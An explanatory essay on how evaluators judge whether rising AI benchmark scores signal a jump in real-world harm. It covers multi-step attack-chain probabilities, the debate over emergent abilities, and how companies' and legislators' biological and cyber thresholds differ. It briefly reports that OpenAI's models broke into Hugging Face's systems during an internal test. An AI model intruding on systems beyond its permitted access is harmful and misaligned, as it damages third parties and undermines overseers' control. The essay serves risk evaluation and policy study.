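# How evaluators judge when rising AI test scores mean a jump in real-world harm

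## Why steady gains on tests can bring a sudden rise in harm

Before a company releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious damage, such as breaking into a corporate network or making a biological weapon. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way so that evaluators can compare models. If a new model scores 70% on a benchmark where the previous one scored 60%, someone has to judge whether the world has become more dangerous, and the ten-point gain isn't enough to tell. The model may only be answering a few more textbook questions whose answers any determined attacker could have looked up, or it may have become just good enough to get an amateur through a step at which every amateur used to fail.

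Evaluators often compare a new model with an old one. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, says that if a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer already judged safe enough to release, the new one is probably safe enough too. This works for models at or below the level of their predecessors. But the models people worry about are the ones that beat all earlier models, and these have no such reference point.

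Several developers have therefore published safety frameworks, policies that set out in advance which abilities trigger which safeguards. The frameworks are meant to ensure timely action at a harm threshold, the point at which the expected harm from a model rises sharply or becomes unacceptable. Nobody can observe that point before release, so the frameworks use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as significantly helping people with a basic technical background make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Evaluators cannot safely test that either, so they use a proxy test, a measurable task whose score stands in for the dangerous ability. They must then infer capability from the 70% score, and harm from capability, and a steady rise in the score can become much less steady at either step.

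Both inferences need a baseline, which is what people can do, or how much harm they cause, without the model. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that explains only what people could find with a search engine gives no uplift, however high its score. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from CSIS, a Washington research institute, uses this comparison to define a dangerous capability as a skill that materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm.

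An evaluator can err by judging a model to be below a threshold it has passed (a missed crossing) or above one it has not reached (a false alarm). If harm rises steadily with the score, both errors are small and the next test can correct them. If harm stays flat for a long time and then rises sharply, a missed crossing could lead to severe harm. Much of the argument for strict thresholds depends on harm following this second pattern.

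### Why harm might jump

The main argument for a jump is that the chances of success at each step of an attack multiply. A serious attack is usually an attack chain, a sequence of steps that the attacker must complete. Evaluators can test an AI model on one in a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for safe testing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one such range, The Last Ones, which imitates a corporate network. The attacker must extract sensitive data from a protected internal database, in 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. If we assume that the steps are independent, that each has the same chance of success p, and that any failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing the attack is p³².

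| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Length of chain with even odds of completion |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 in 12.6 million | 1.4 steps |
| 70% | 1 in 90,000 | 1.9 steps |
| 80% | 0.08% | 3.1 steps |
| 90% | 3% | 6.6 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 13.5 steps |
| 98% | 52% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 69 steps |

The first two rows use the 60% and 70% scores from the opening example as if they were the chance of success at each step, which benchmark scores rarely are. Between those rows, the attack becomes about 140 times more likely but remains practically impossible. Raising the chance per step from 90% to 98% takes the attack from very unlikely to more likely than not. One extra percentage point per step adds about 1.5 points to the chance of completing the whole chain at 90%, and about 20 points at 98%.

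The last column solves the formula for task length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the longest task a model can finish with probability s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives a length of H = ln(s)/ln(p), which grows without limit as p approaches 100%. A benchmark of short tasks can therefore look nearly finished, with each new model adding a point or less, just when the length of attack a model can complete is growing fastest.

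The curve p³² is smooth but steep, and evaluators see only the few points on it where developers release models. If p is 90% for one model and 98% for its successor, the difference will look like a jump and have the same consequences as one.

The formula assumes that the chance of failure stays the same throughout a task and that a model never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues made both assumptions to derive the formula, then tested how real models behave. They gave models the full plan and all the knowledge needed to keep a long running sum, so that only execution could go wrong. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models make more errors once their context contains their own earlier errors. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering.

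Findings on more realistic work have changed more than once. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) examined AI agents' success on 170 software, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks of different lengths. Success fell with length roughly as if the agent had a constant risk of failing for each minute a human would need, which is the pattern a chain of independent steps would produce. In 2026 Ord withdrew this conclusion, saying instead that the risks "systematically decline as the task goes on." *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes this revision and shows that the curve alone cannot establish whether risk declines during a task, because a mix of tasks with constant risks, some high and some low, produces the same curve as tasks whose risk declines. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two cases, but only under assumptions that the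 data cannot verify. In the public data, these runs gave no clear sign of a decline for any model. For five frontier models in the older of two data releases, they suggested that the risk does not decline and may rise.

Zhao cites a more useful number for evaluators from earlier work by Nguyen and Fithian. When a model tried the same task several times, 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. So a model mostly either can do a task or can't. If the steps of an attack are correlated in the same way, so that a model that manages one will probably manage the next, the chance of completing the whole chain is higher than p³². In the extreme case, where success at one step guarantees success at all the others, a model with a 90% chance at each step has a 90% chance of completing the chain, rather than 3%.

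*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes common minimum thresholds across companies, avoids part of this problem by defining each phase's probability as conditional on success in all the earlier phases. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of completing every phase, without assuming independence. Someone still has to estimate the conditional probabilities, though, and the paper acknowledges that its own estimates neglect correlation between stages. The result also depends on what counts as a step. If The Last Ones is divided into its 9 milestones, a 90% success rate on each gives 39% for the whole. An attacker with that rate is far better than one who succeeds 90% of the time on each of 32 steps, so a success rate per step is hard to interpret without knowing how big the steps are.

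The least realistic part of the example is probably the assumption that every step is equally hard. Suppose instead that 31 of the steps succeed 99% of the time and the remaining one succeeds 5% of the time. The average success rate over the steps is 96%, but the whole chain succeeds less than 4% of the time. If a model raises the hard step's success rate from 5% to 50%, the average rises by only about a point and a half, while the chance of completing the attack rises from under 4% to 37%. A step like this, which stops most would-be attackers, is called a bottleneck, and an average score can hide it almost completely.

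Bottlenecks also affect how many people can carry out an attack. CSIS pictures each actor with a ladder to a gate, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for that actor. The rungs are expertise, money, materials, access and whatever else the actor already has. A state programme may have nearly all the rungs and a novice very few, so the same model adds a very different amount of danger depending on who uses it. People with harmful intentions may well be clustered at certain heights rather than spread evenly, so a better model could bring many of them to the gate at once. If ten such people have every skill an attack needs and a thousand lack the same single skill, a model that supplies it multiplies the number of capable attackers by about a hundred, and one small improvement may be enough to do this.

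The same reasoning also shows that a model may improve enormously at one step without raising the risk, because another step still stops people. This possibility gets less attention. If those thousand people each lack two things they need, a model that supplies only one enables none of them to cause harm. CSIS makes this point about biology, where a model can offer sophisticated laboratory guidance but cannot replace the materials or the physical experiments.

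Cost can be a bottleneck too. Suppose an attack brings in $10,000 when it works and works 3% of the time, so an attempt brings in $300 on average (the figures are invented). If each attempt takes $1,000 of a skilled person's time, attackers lose money on average. If a model does the work for $100, they have reason to try every target they can find, even though the success rate hasn't changed. Repeated attempts can also make up for a low success rate. With a 3% chance each time, about twenty independent attempts give roughly even odds of at least one success. Twenty attempts on one target probably help less than that, because repeated runs often give the same result, so the argument is stronger for attackers who can spread their attempts over many victims. In Anterola and colleagues' model of cyber risk, AI increases the number of attempts as well as each attempt's chance of success. However,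 the numbers of attempts they enter are their own illustrative estimates, not counts of attacks, so the model's case for a surge in attempts rests on reasoning.

### Why it might not

Each of these arguments is about one path to harm, or one group of attackers who lack one thing. Total harm combines many paths and groups, so it can rise much more smoothly than the harm from any one of them.

A large gain on one test can bring a much smaller rise in harm when attackers have alternative routes. An attacker can get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, so Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of getting in as one minus the chance that both routes fail. If the trick works 60% of the time and the exploit 10%, the attacker gets in 64% of the time. A model that makes the exploit five times as reliable raises this only to 80%. Someone who tested exploitation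 alone would see a bottleneck disappear, even though attackers could already get around it by tricking an employee.

Variety among targets has a similar effect. If a third of targets take 8 steps to compromise, a third 16 and a third 32, then raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% to 98% raises the average chance of success across all targets from 22% to 43% to 70%. That is a little over a threefold rise, compared with about fifteenfold for the 32-step targets alone. Real targets differ much more than those in this example.

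Incomplete attacks can also do harm. Some criminals, called initial access brokers, break into networks and sell access to others, and Anterola and colleagues include them in their scenarios. A model that reliably gets a third of the way through a long attack chain is already useful to these criminals, so some of the harm arrives well before the first complete attack. Defenders have the same technology, however. CSIS reports that after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. If defenders keep pace, harm per attempt can fall while the models' scores rise.

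The smoothing is weakest for catastrophes. If a plot to release a pathogen fails at the last step, it infects nobody, and there are few such plots to average over. But most of this literature uses expected harm (the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success), which can rise continuously even when catastrophes come one at a time and without warning.

Some sharp thresholds exist because people set them. California and New York have laws that require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks. As Anterola and colleagues summarise these laws, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Harm to 51 people is not different in kind from harm to 50. But a company must either release a model or hold it back, and a safeguard is either required or not, so someone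 has to set a cutoff on a continuous scale.

Anterola and colleagues propose a binary trigger for cyber risk, under which enhanced safeguards begin once a model's rate of completing the whole 32-step range is distinguishable from zero. Their first reason is that no model from before 2026 had completed the range and then two did in April 2026, which they regard as a real change of regime. Their second is that a limit of zero is harder to dispute than a limit of 5%. The second reason seems stronger, because a score of zero depends partly on how the test is run. The same paper reports that success keeps rising with the amount of computation a model may spend on an attempt, with no sign of a plateau, so a model that scores zero on one budget may complete the attack on a larger one. The number of trials matters too, since a model with a true success rate of 20% will fail all ten attempts in about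 one series of ten in nine. Anterola and colleagues would therefore fix the budget and the number of trials in advance, which makes the trigger fair and checkable, but the exact threshold still depends partly on those choices.

A reasonable reading of all this is that harm can rise steeply in reality, even though people choose where to set the threshold for acting on it. Nobody has measured how steep the real rise is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, notes that the evidence for some emerging risks, especially those from future capabilities, comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk as something researchers need to develop.

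### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about whether test scores, rather than harm, can rise suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Arithmetic was a leading example. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then did far better than chance at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Google's LaMDA showed the same jump at 68 billion.

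Another case shows that one model's failure on a test doesn't mean larger models will fail too. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the design was at fault. Google later built a larger model, PaLM, on much the same design, and at 540 billion parameters it could do the task.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Their explanation follows the same logic as the attack-chain formula. If a model's chance of getting each token (a small unit of text) right rises smoothly with size, and a five-token answer counts only when every token is right, the chance of a correct answer is the single-token chance to the fifth power. That stays near zero for a long time and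 then climbs steeply. Earlier work had marked GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems as entirely right or wrong. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they added more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the sums got a few right. Across BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing models, where no one had reported any, by choosing a suitable cut-off.

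The "mirage" paper argues that some reported emergent abilities were artefacts, but it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models, as its section on limitations makes clear. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring might make steady improvement look like a jump. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on tasks that only required choosing among options.

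The remaining disagreement was about which score matters. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to the critics, gives the example of 15 + 23. The person asking wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of no use to them. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), an essay on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, uses the comparison of an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows gradually with practice, while the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain within a short stretch of training. Both measurements are correct, and the essay argues that when every part of a task must succeed, the sudden rise reflects something real.

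The same reasoning applies to attacks. If only a completed attack does harm, an intruder who gets through 31 steps and is locked out at the last has stolen nothing, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that tracks the damage. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that such a score can mislead evaluators about how a model's underlying skill develops, but they did not show that it misleads them about consequences, which are what matter for a safety decision. The partial score is still useful as a warning because it changes while the all-or-nothing score stays at zero, though how good a warning it gives is less certain. Wei wrote that there was no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict when the sharp ones would start to rise. The blog essay adds to this doubt by pointing out that people may not know how to break a hard task into predictable parts until someone has solved it.

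Researchers still debate whether apparent jumps in ability come from how tests are scored. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, treats scoring as the first explanation to check in any claim of emergence, and considers a claim stronger if the jump still appears under a different measure. Several groups say that some jumps do. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps even under continuous measures. It also argues that some of these measures are flawed, because a model can improve on them by learning which answers are common in general, without learning which answer belongs to which question.

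A recent result conflicts with both camps' views. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small models repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. In one experiment they reset the last layer of a model with half a billion parameters in 80 different ways and retrained it on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. The results fell into two clusters, copies that had learned to handle the questions and copies that had not, with little in between. The clusters remained under a continuous measure. A model three times the size succeeded every time. On this account, the jump is real for any single model, but the chance that a training run succeeds changes gradually with size.

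*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed models of 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten different starting points for each size. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability that a model gave to the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next. This probability is a continuous measure of a single prediction, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the leap. The leap coincided with the model learning which parts of the preceding text to use. Copying that learned pattern into the checkpoint just before the leap recovered most of the ability early. Larger models made the leap sooner and more reliably.

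*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey of the field from October 2026, still presents the suddenness of emergence as contested. The new experiments use models thousands of times smaller than GPT-3's successors and mostly simple tasks, so they are weak evidence about whether a dangerous skill would appear abruptly in a frontier model. But they do weaken the assumption that if average scores rise smoothly across many models, they will also rise smoothly from one particular model to the next. Zhao and colleagues could see the two clusters because they did dozens of training runs at each size. That is prohibitively expensive at the largest scales, so the evaluator gets a single model and cannot tell from its predecessor's scores which cluster it will fall into.

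## Putting the threshold into words

Because earlier models' scores are an unreliable guide to a new one, developers have to decide before testing which findings would matter. They do this by writing thresholds into their safety frameworks. Small differences in wording can lead two companies to opposite conclusions from the same results on the same model, for example if one company's threshold covers help to novices and the other's covers help to experts.

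### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is a numerical limit on risk itself. For example, a company might decide that a model may add no more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. This directly limits what people want to prevent, but nobody can yet estimate such a chance reliably. Nuclear engineers can draw on records of how often components fail. By contrast, the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that any numbers often come from experts.

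A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. Developers can calculate that computation before training starts, and the result is hard to dispute. It doesn't predict danger well, though, because a newer model can do more than an older one that took more computation to train. Lawmakers use compute thresholds mainly to decide which models a law covers. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶.

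Most companies have chosen capability thresholds, which are easier to test than risk thresholds and indicate danger better than computation thresholds. Their weakness is that harm also depends on other factors, such as whether attackers have a laboratory and materials.

An outcome-based threshold is defined by how much a model would contribute to a threat scenario, such as a non-expert making a biological weapon. This ties the evaluation to a particular harm. But someone has to write realistic scenarios, and the threshold won't cover an attack nobody thought of. Meta applies its version to a planned deployment as well as to a model, so the same model could be acceptable on the company's own servers but not as a free download.

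In practice the last two kinds overlap. "Can significantly help a novice make a weapon" describes both an ability and a scenario, and the Frontier Model Forum treats companies' versions of it as variations on one threshold.

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company usually assesses it more closely and strengthens its safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The company then applies a second threshold to decide whether the model is safe enough to release with those safeguards in place. A model can therefore cross the capability threshold and still be released.

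### What the companies have written

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published policies. Common elements include capability thresholds, protection against model theft, safeguards on the model's use, and conditions for halting a release or further development.

The table shows how the details of biological thresholds differ across OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Amazon's framework as of May 2025.

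| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | How much help | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody (the model works through connected equipment) | Not stated | Enough to "enable" it | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole production cycle without people |
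| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Not stated | Enough to add expected harm | Cause harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, non-novel | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | "Significantly help" | Create or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Replace a world-leading specialist | Develop and deploy a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse |
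| Amazon | People who are not subject experts | Publicly available research and tools | "Material uplift" | "Reliably" produce and deploy a weapon |

Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a known agent but can't help with releasing it. The model meets OpenAI's High wording, which only requires help with creating the threat. It arguably doesn't meet Anthropic's or Amazon's wording, since both also require help with deploying the agent. If only one novice in twenty succeeds with the model's help, it arguably also fails Amazon's "reliably" condition. A model that gives some help to trained biologists working on a known agent counts as "medium" under Microsoft's 2025 framework, but none of the thresholds in the table clearly covers it.

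In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High level covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. The Critical level covers a model that can, without human help, develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High level as vague and the Critical level as extremely high. It also objects to the word "automating", because a model might make human attackers much more effective long before it could replace them.

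Google DeepMind's cyber level would cover such a model. It applies when a model, alone or helping a person, gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. The previous version, from February 2025, required the model to reduce attackers' costs by an order of magnitude or more. The new wording is closer to a risk threshold because it refers directly to harm, but it no longer includes a number. To apply it, an evaluator also has to judge how many attacks there would be and how much damage they would do, which no test of the model can show.

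OpenAI now has a second wording in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines cyber risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". That could include help to human attackers. In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI said it was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

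### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and some of the most important changes are only a few words long.

Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It set two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. CBRN-3 covered significant help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons for people with a basic science background. Evaluators were to compare what attackers could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year but no special expertise. CBRN-4 covered substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes.

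Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) replaced CBRN-3 with a threshold for "non-novel" weapons. It dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, the 2023 comparison and the one-year limit. It also changed "or" to "and", so the model must help people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, and added that the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. On a literal reading, each of the last two changes makes the threshold harder to reach. For example, a model that only helped people obtain a weapon could have met the old wording but not the new one.

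The same version replaced CBRN-4 with a threshold for novel weapons that no longer required the attackers to be states. The new threshold covered significant help to threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, in making and using weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also changed. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that some of the old policy's unilateral commitments became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will strive to advance these but doesn't promise to follow them on its own. It still commits to at least its existing safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, when a model reaches either weapons threshold. Anthropic explains the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections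 set the pace.

In version 3.3, from May 2026, Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold again "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4, from July, kept the new wording. A model now meets the threshold if it can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. The footnotes describe a team that might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. With the model, the team could do the whole job, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

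Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the revised threshold considers only the replacement of scarce experts, not other ways a model could help. The criticism is fair, because a model that made expert teams ten times faster but still left them needing the specialist could have met the February threshold and would not meet this one. But the revision also made the threshold easier to reach by requiring a weapon comparable to COVID-19 or worse, rather than far worse. A model that replaced the specialist for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 would therefore meet only the new threshold.

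This difference may already have affected a decision. According to a news summary on the brokerage site Webull, Anthropic now acts as though its models can significantly help relevant threat actors with chemical or biological weapons, but it has not said that they can replace the scarce experts. Under February's wording, significant help met the threshold if the weapon could be destructive enough.

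None of these versions contains a formal threshold for cyberattacks. The October 2024 version said cyber operations "require significant investigation", according to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Nearly two years later, version 3.4 has thresholds for the two kinds of weapon, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but still not for cyberattacks. One argument for the omission is that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Mowshowitz understands this argument but thinks a company has to deal with cyber risk in practice.

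The gap became more visible in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. The same test results would not have crossed a cyber threshold under Anthropic's policy, because the policy doesn't define a level of cyber ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic still addresses cyber risk in separate documents, which cover legal requirements that go beyond the policy.

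### Which attacker, and compared with what?

OpenAI's threshold mainly describes attackers by skill, and Google DeepMind's by resources. These criteria cover different people, since a wealthy extremist group without a biologist has resources but no skill, while a disgruntled postdoctoral researcher has skill but no resources. The choice also affects how many people the threshold covers. There are far more novices than experts, but experts start much closer to success and could make something more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on the importance of measuring how much AI helps low-skilled actors.

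The choice of baseline can decide the result even when everyone agrees on the attacker. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2023, and each new generation of models adds five percentage points (the figures are invented). After five generations, 35% can do it. A company that counts a ten-point increase as significant never finds one if it compares each model with those already available, but finds one at the second generation if it keeps the 2023 baseline. The Frontier Model Forum calls the problem with the first approach "risk creep".

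A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. If attackers can already use another model that is just as good, comparing a new model with the tools of 2021 shows how much the available tools have improved, but not whether withholding the new model would protect anyone. A company that keeps the old baseline may also fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards.

Some companies use both approaches at different stages. OpenAI's High threshold for biology has a fixed 2021 baseline, but its framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another company has released a similar model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly and stay more protective than the other company. Microsoft compares a model with what is currently available, including models that anyone can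 download, so each such release raises the threshold for Microsoft's next model.

### How much uplift is significant?

Every company in the Frontier Model Forum's comparison described the uplift that matters with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". These words could refer to a relative or an absolute increase. If a model raises novices' chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, their chance is ten times as high but has risen by less than one percentage point. If it raises experts' chance from 40% to 60%, their chance is only one and a half times as high but has risen by 20 points.

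Which of these is worse depends on how many people try. If a thousand novices and ten experts try (these figures are also invented), the model adds nine successes among the novices and two among the experts. With only a hundred novices, it adds about one success among them, so the experts become the bigger concern. A threshold that mentions only "significant" help leaves this calculation to the company's judgment, and two careful evaluators could reasonably do it differently.

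### How severe a harm?

For severity, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do give the figures mentioned earlier, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 also requires that the harm come from a single incident and that the billion dollars be damage to property. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, set the threshold for deaths or serious injuries at 100 people, so the final number is partly a result of negotiation.

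Company definitions are usually much more demanding. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. COVID-19, which Anthropic uses as a comparison for novel weapons, has killed at least seven million people by official counts, about 140,000 times the California figure. An attack could therefore count as catastrophic under the law but fall far below the level of harm a company had in mind when it wrote its threshold. Anthropic acknowledges the difference and says it meets statutory definitions through separate compliance frameworks.

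In California, harm that reaches the legal definition's figures doesn't automatically qualify. It must also come from a model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A billion-dollar attack in which a criminal directed the model at every stage might not qualify under the cyberattack provision. The same question about automation arises with OpenAI's High level.

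SB 53 also doesn't specify how capable a model has to be to create such a risk. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess their own thresholds. The state sets the level of harm, but each company has to work out which abilities could lead to it.

SB 53 uses these figures to define the risks that companies must plan for, but a draft federal bill written by Anthropic would use them to limit when the government could act. Politico obtained the draft in October 2026. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that it would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said this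 would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised a revision.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define "systemic risk tiers" for each serious risk, including cyber offence and chemical and biological weapons. The code sets no casualty figure, but the tiers must be measurable, describe what models can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. A company that signs the code therefore needs a cyber tier for European purposes, even if its main safety policy lacks one.

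### Should there be a number?

Critics of the frameworks want companies to be more precise. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The paper found that companies generally had not set a quantitative limit on the risk they would tolerate, and that "material uplift" had no number attached. Without a number, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept to its own threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents several of these companies, concedes that the ambiguity complicates comparisons between organisations and says a consensus on the meaning of "significant" might be useful.

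The usual reply is that a number would be false precision, because nobody has the evidence to choose it. Anthropic's history supports this. Its first policy required a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that tests should give warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. It dropped the figure because, it said, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support one.

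Numbers can be ambiguous too. In February 2026 Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research at the point where a model could compress two years of progress into one. Readers could take this to mean twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers, but doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic clarified the wording in April and revised it again in July, when it said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

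The objection seems strong against numbers for risk and weaker against numbers for uplift. Nobody can check whether a model has added a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, but researchers can measure how many more novices complete a task with a model than without it. A company could say beforehand how large a difference it would call significant. The figure would be partly arbitrary, like the 50 deaths in the California law, but it would stop the company from deciding what "significant" means after seeing the result.

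Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in 2024, arguing that they can miss new risks or prove too cautious, and that its best tests change too often for its board to approve each one. A developer can also write a test score directly into the threshold, but the threshold is then only as reliable as the test. Anthropic now prefers to require a "strong argument" for safety. It accepts that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

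## Finding the steps that hold attackers back

A threshold specifies an attacker and a harm, but not which of a model's abilities to test. Help with steps that attackers can already manage makes little difference, so evaluators look for the steps that hold attackers back and test the model on those.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment. A company chooses an attacker and a harm, then lists the stages the attacker would go through to cause that harm. Experts use past cases to judge which stages stop most attempts, and evaluators design tests of the abilities those stages require. They set the difficulty by comparing with people of known skill, then test the model alone or a novice using it.

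A model that can't help with one real bottleneck can't enable the attack, but attackers may still face another obstacle even if the model passes the test. The Forum says that when a model gets past every bottleneck evaluators can identify, the company may add safeguards as a precaution or run a larger test that simulates much of the attack.

It is harder to decide how well a model has to do before a bottleneck no longer holds attackers back. In biology, companies may use specialists as the standard and conclude that the bottleneck remains if a novice with the model does much worse than a virologist with a PhD. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes people well below expert level pose little risk. If a stage needs only a competent technician, the test will keep giving reassuring results after the bottleneck is gone.

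### What makes a cyberattack expensive

Google DeepMind has published a detailed example for cyberattacks, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). It argues that the main danger is that AI could sharply reduce the time, money or skill needed for stages of an attack that used to require a lot. Finding an unknown flaw in software, for instance, can take an expert months.

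Rodriguez and colleagues drew on a catalogue by Google's Threat Intelligence Group of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, such as to research published flaws, write more persuasive emails for business fraud and search stolen files for sensitive documents. They combined it with a public database of major incidents and with records from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates breaches. They then picked seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks through flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

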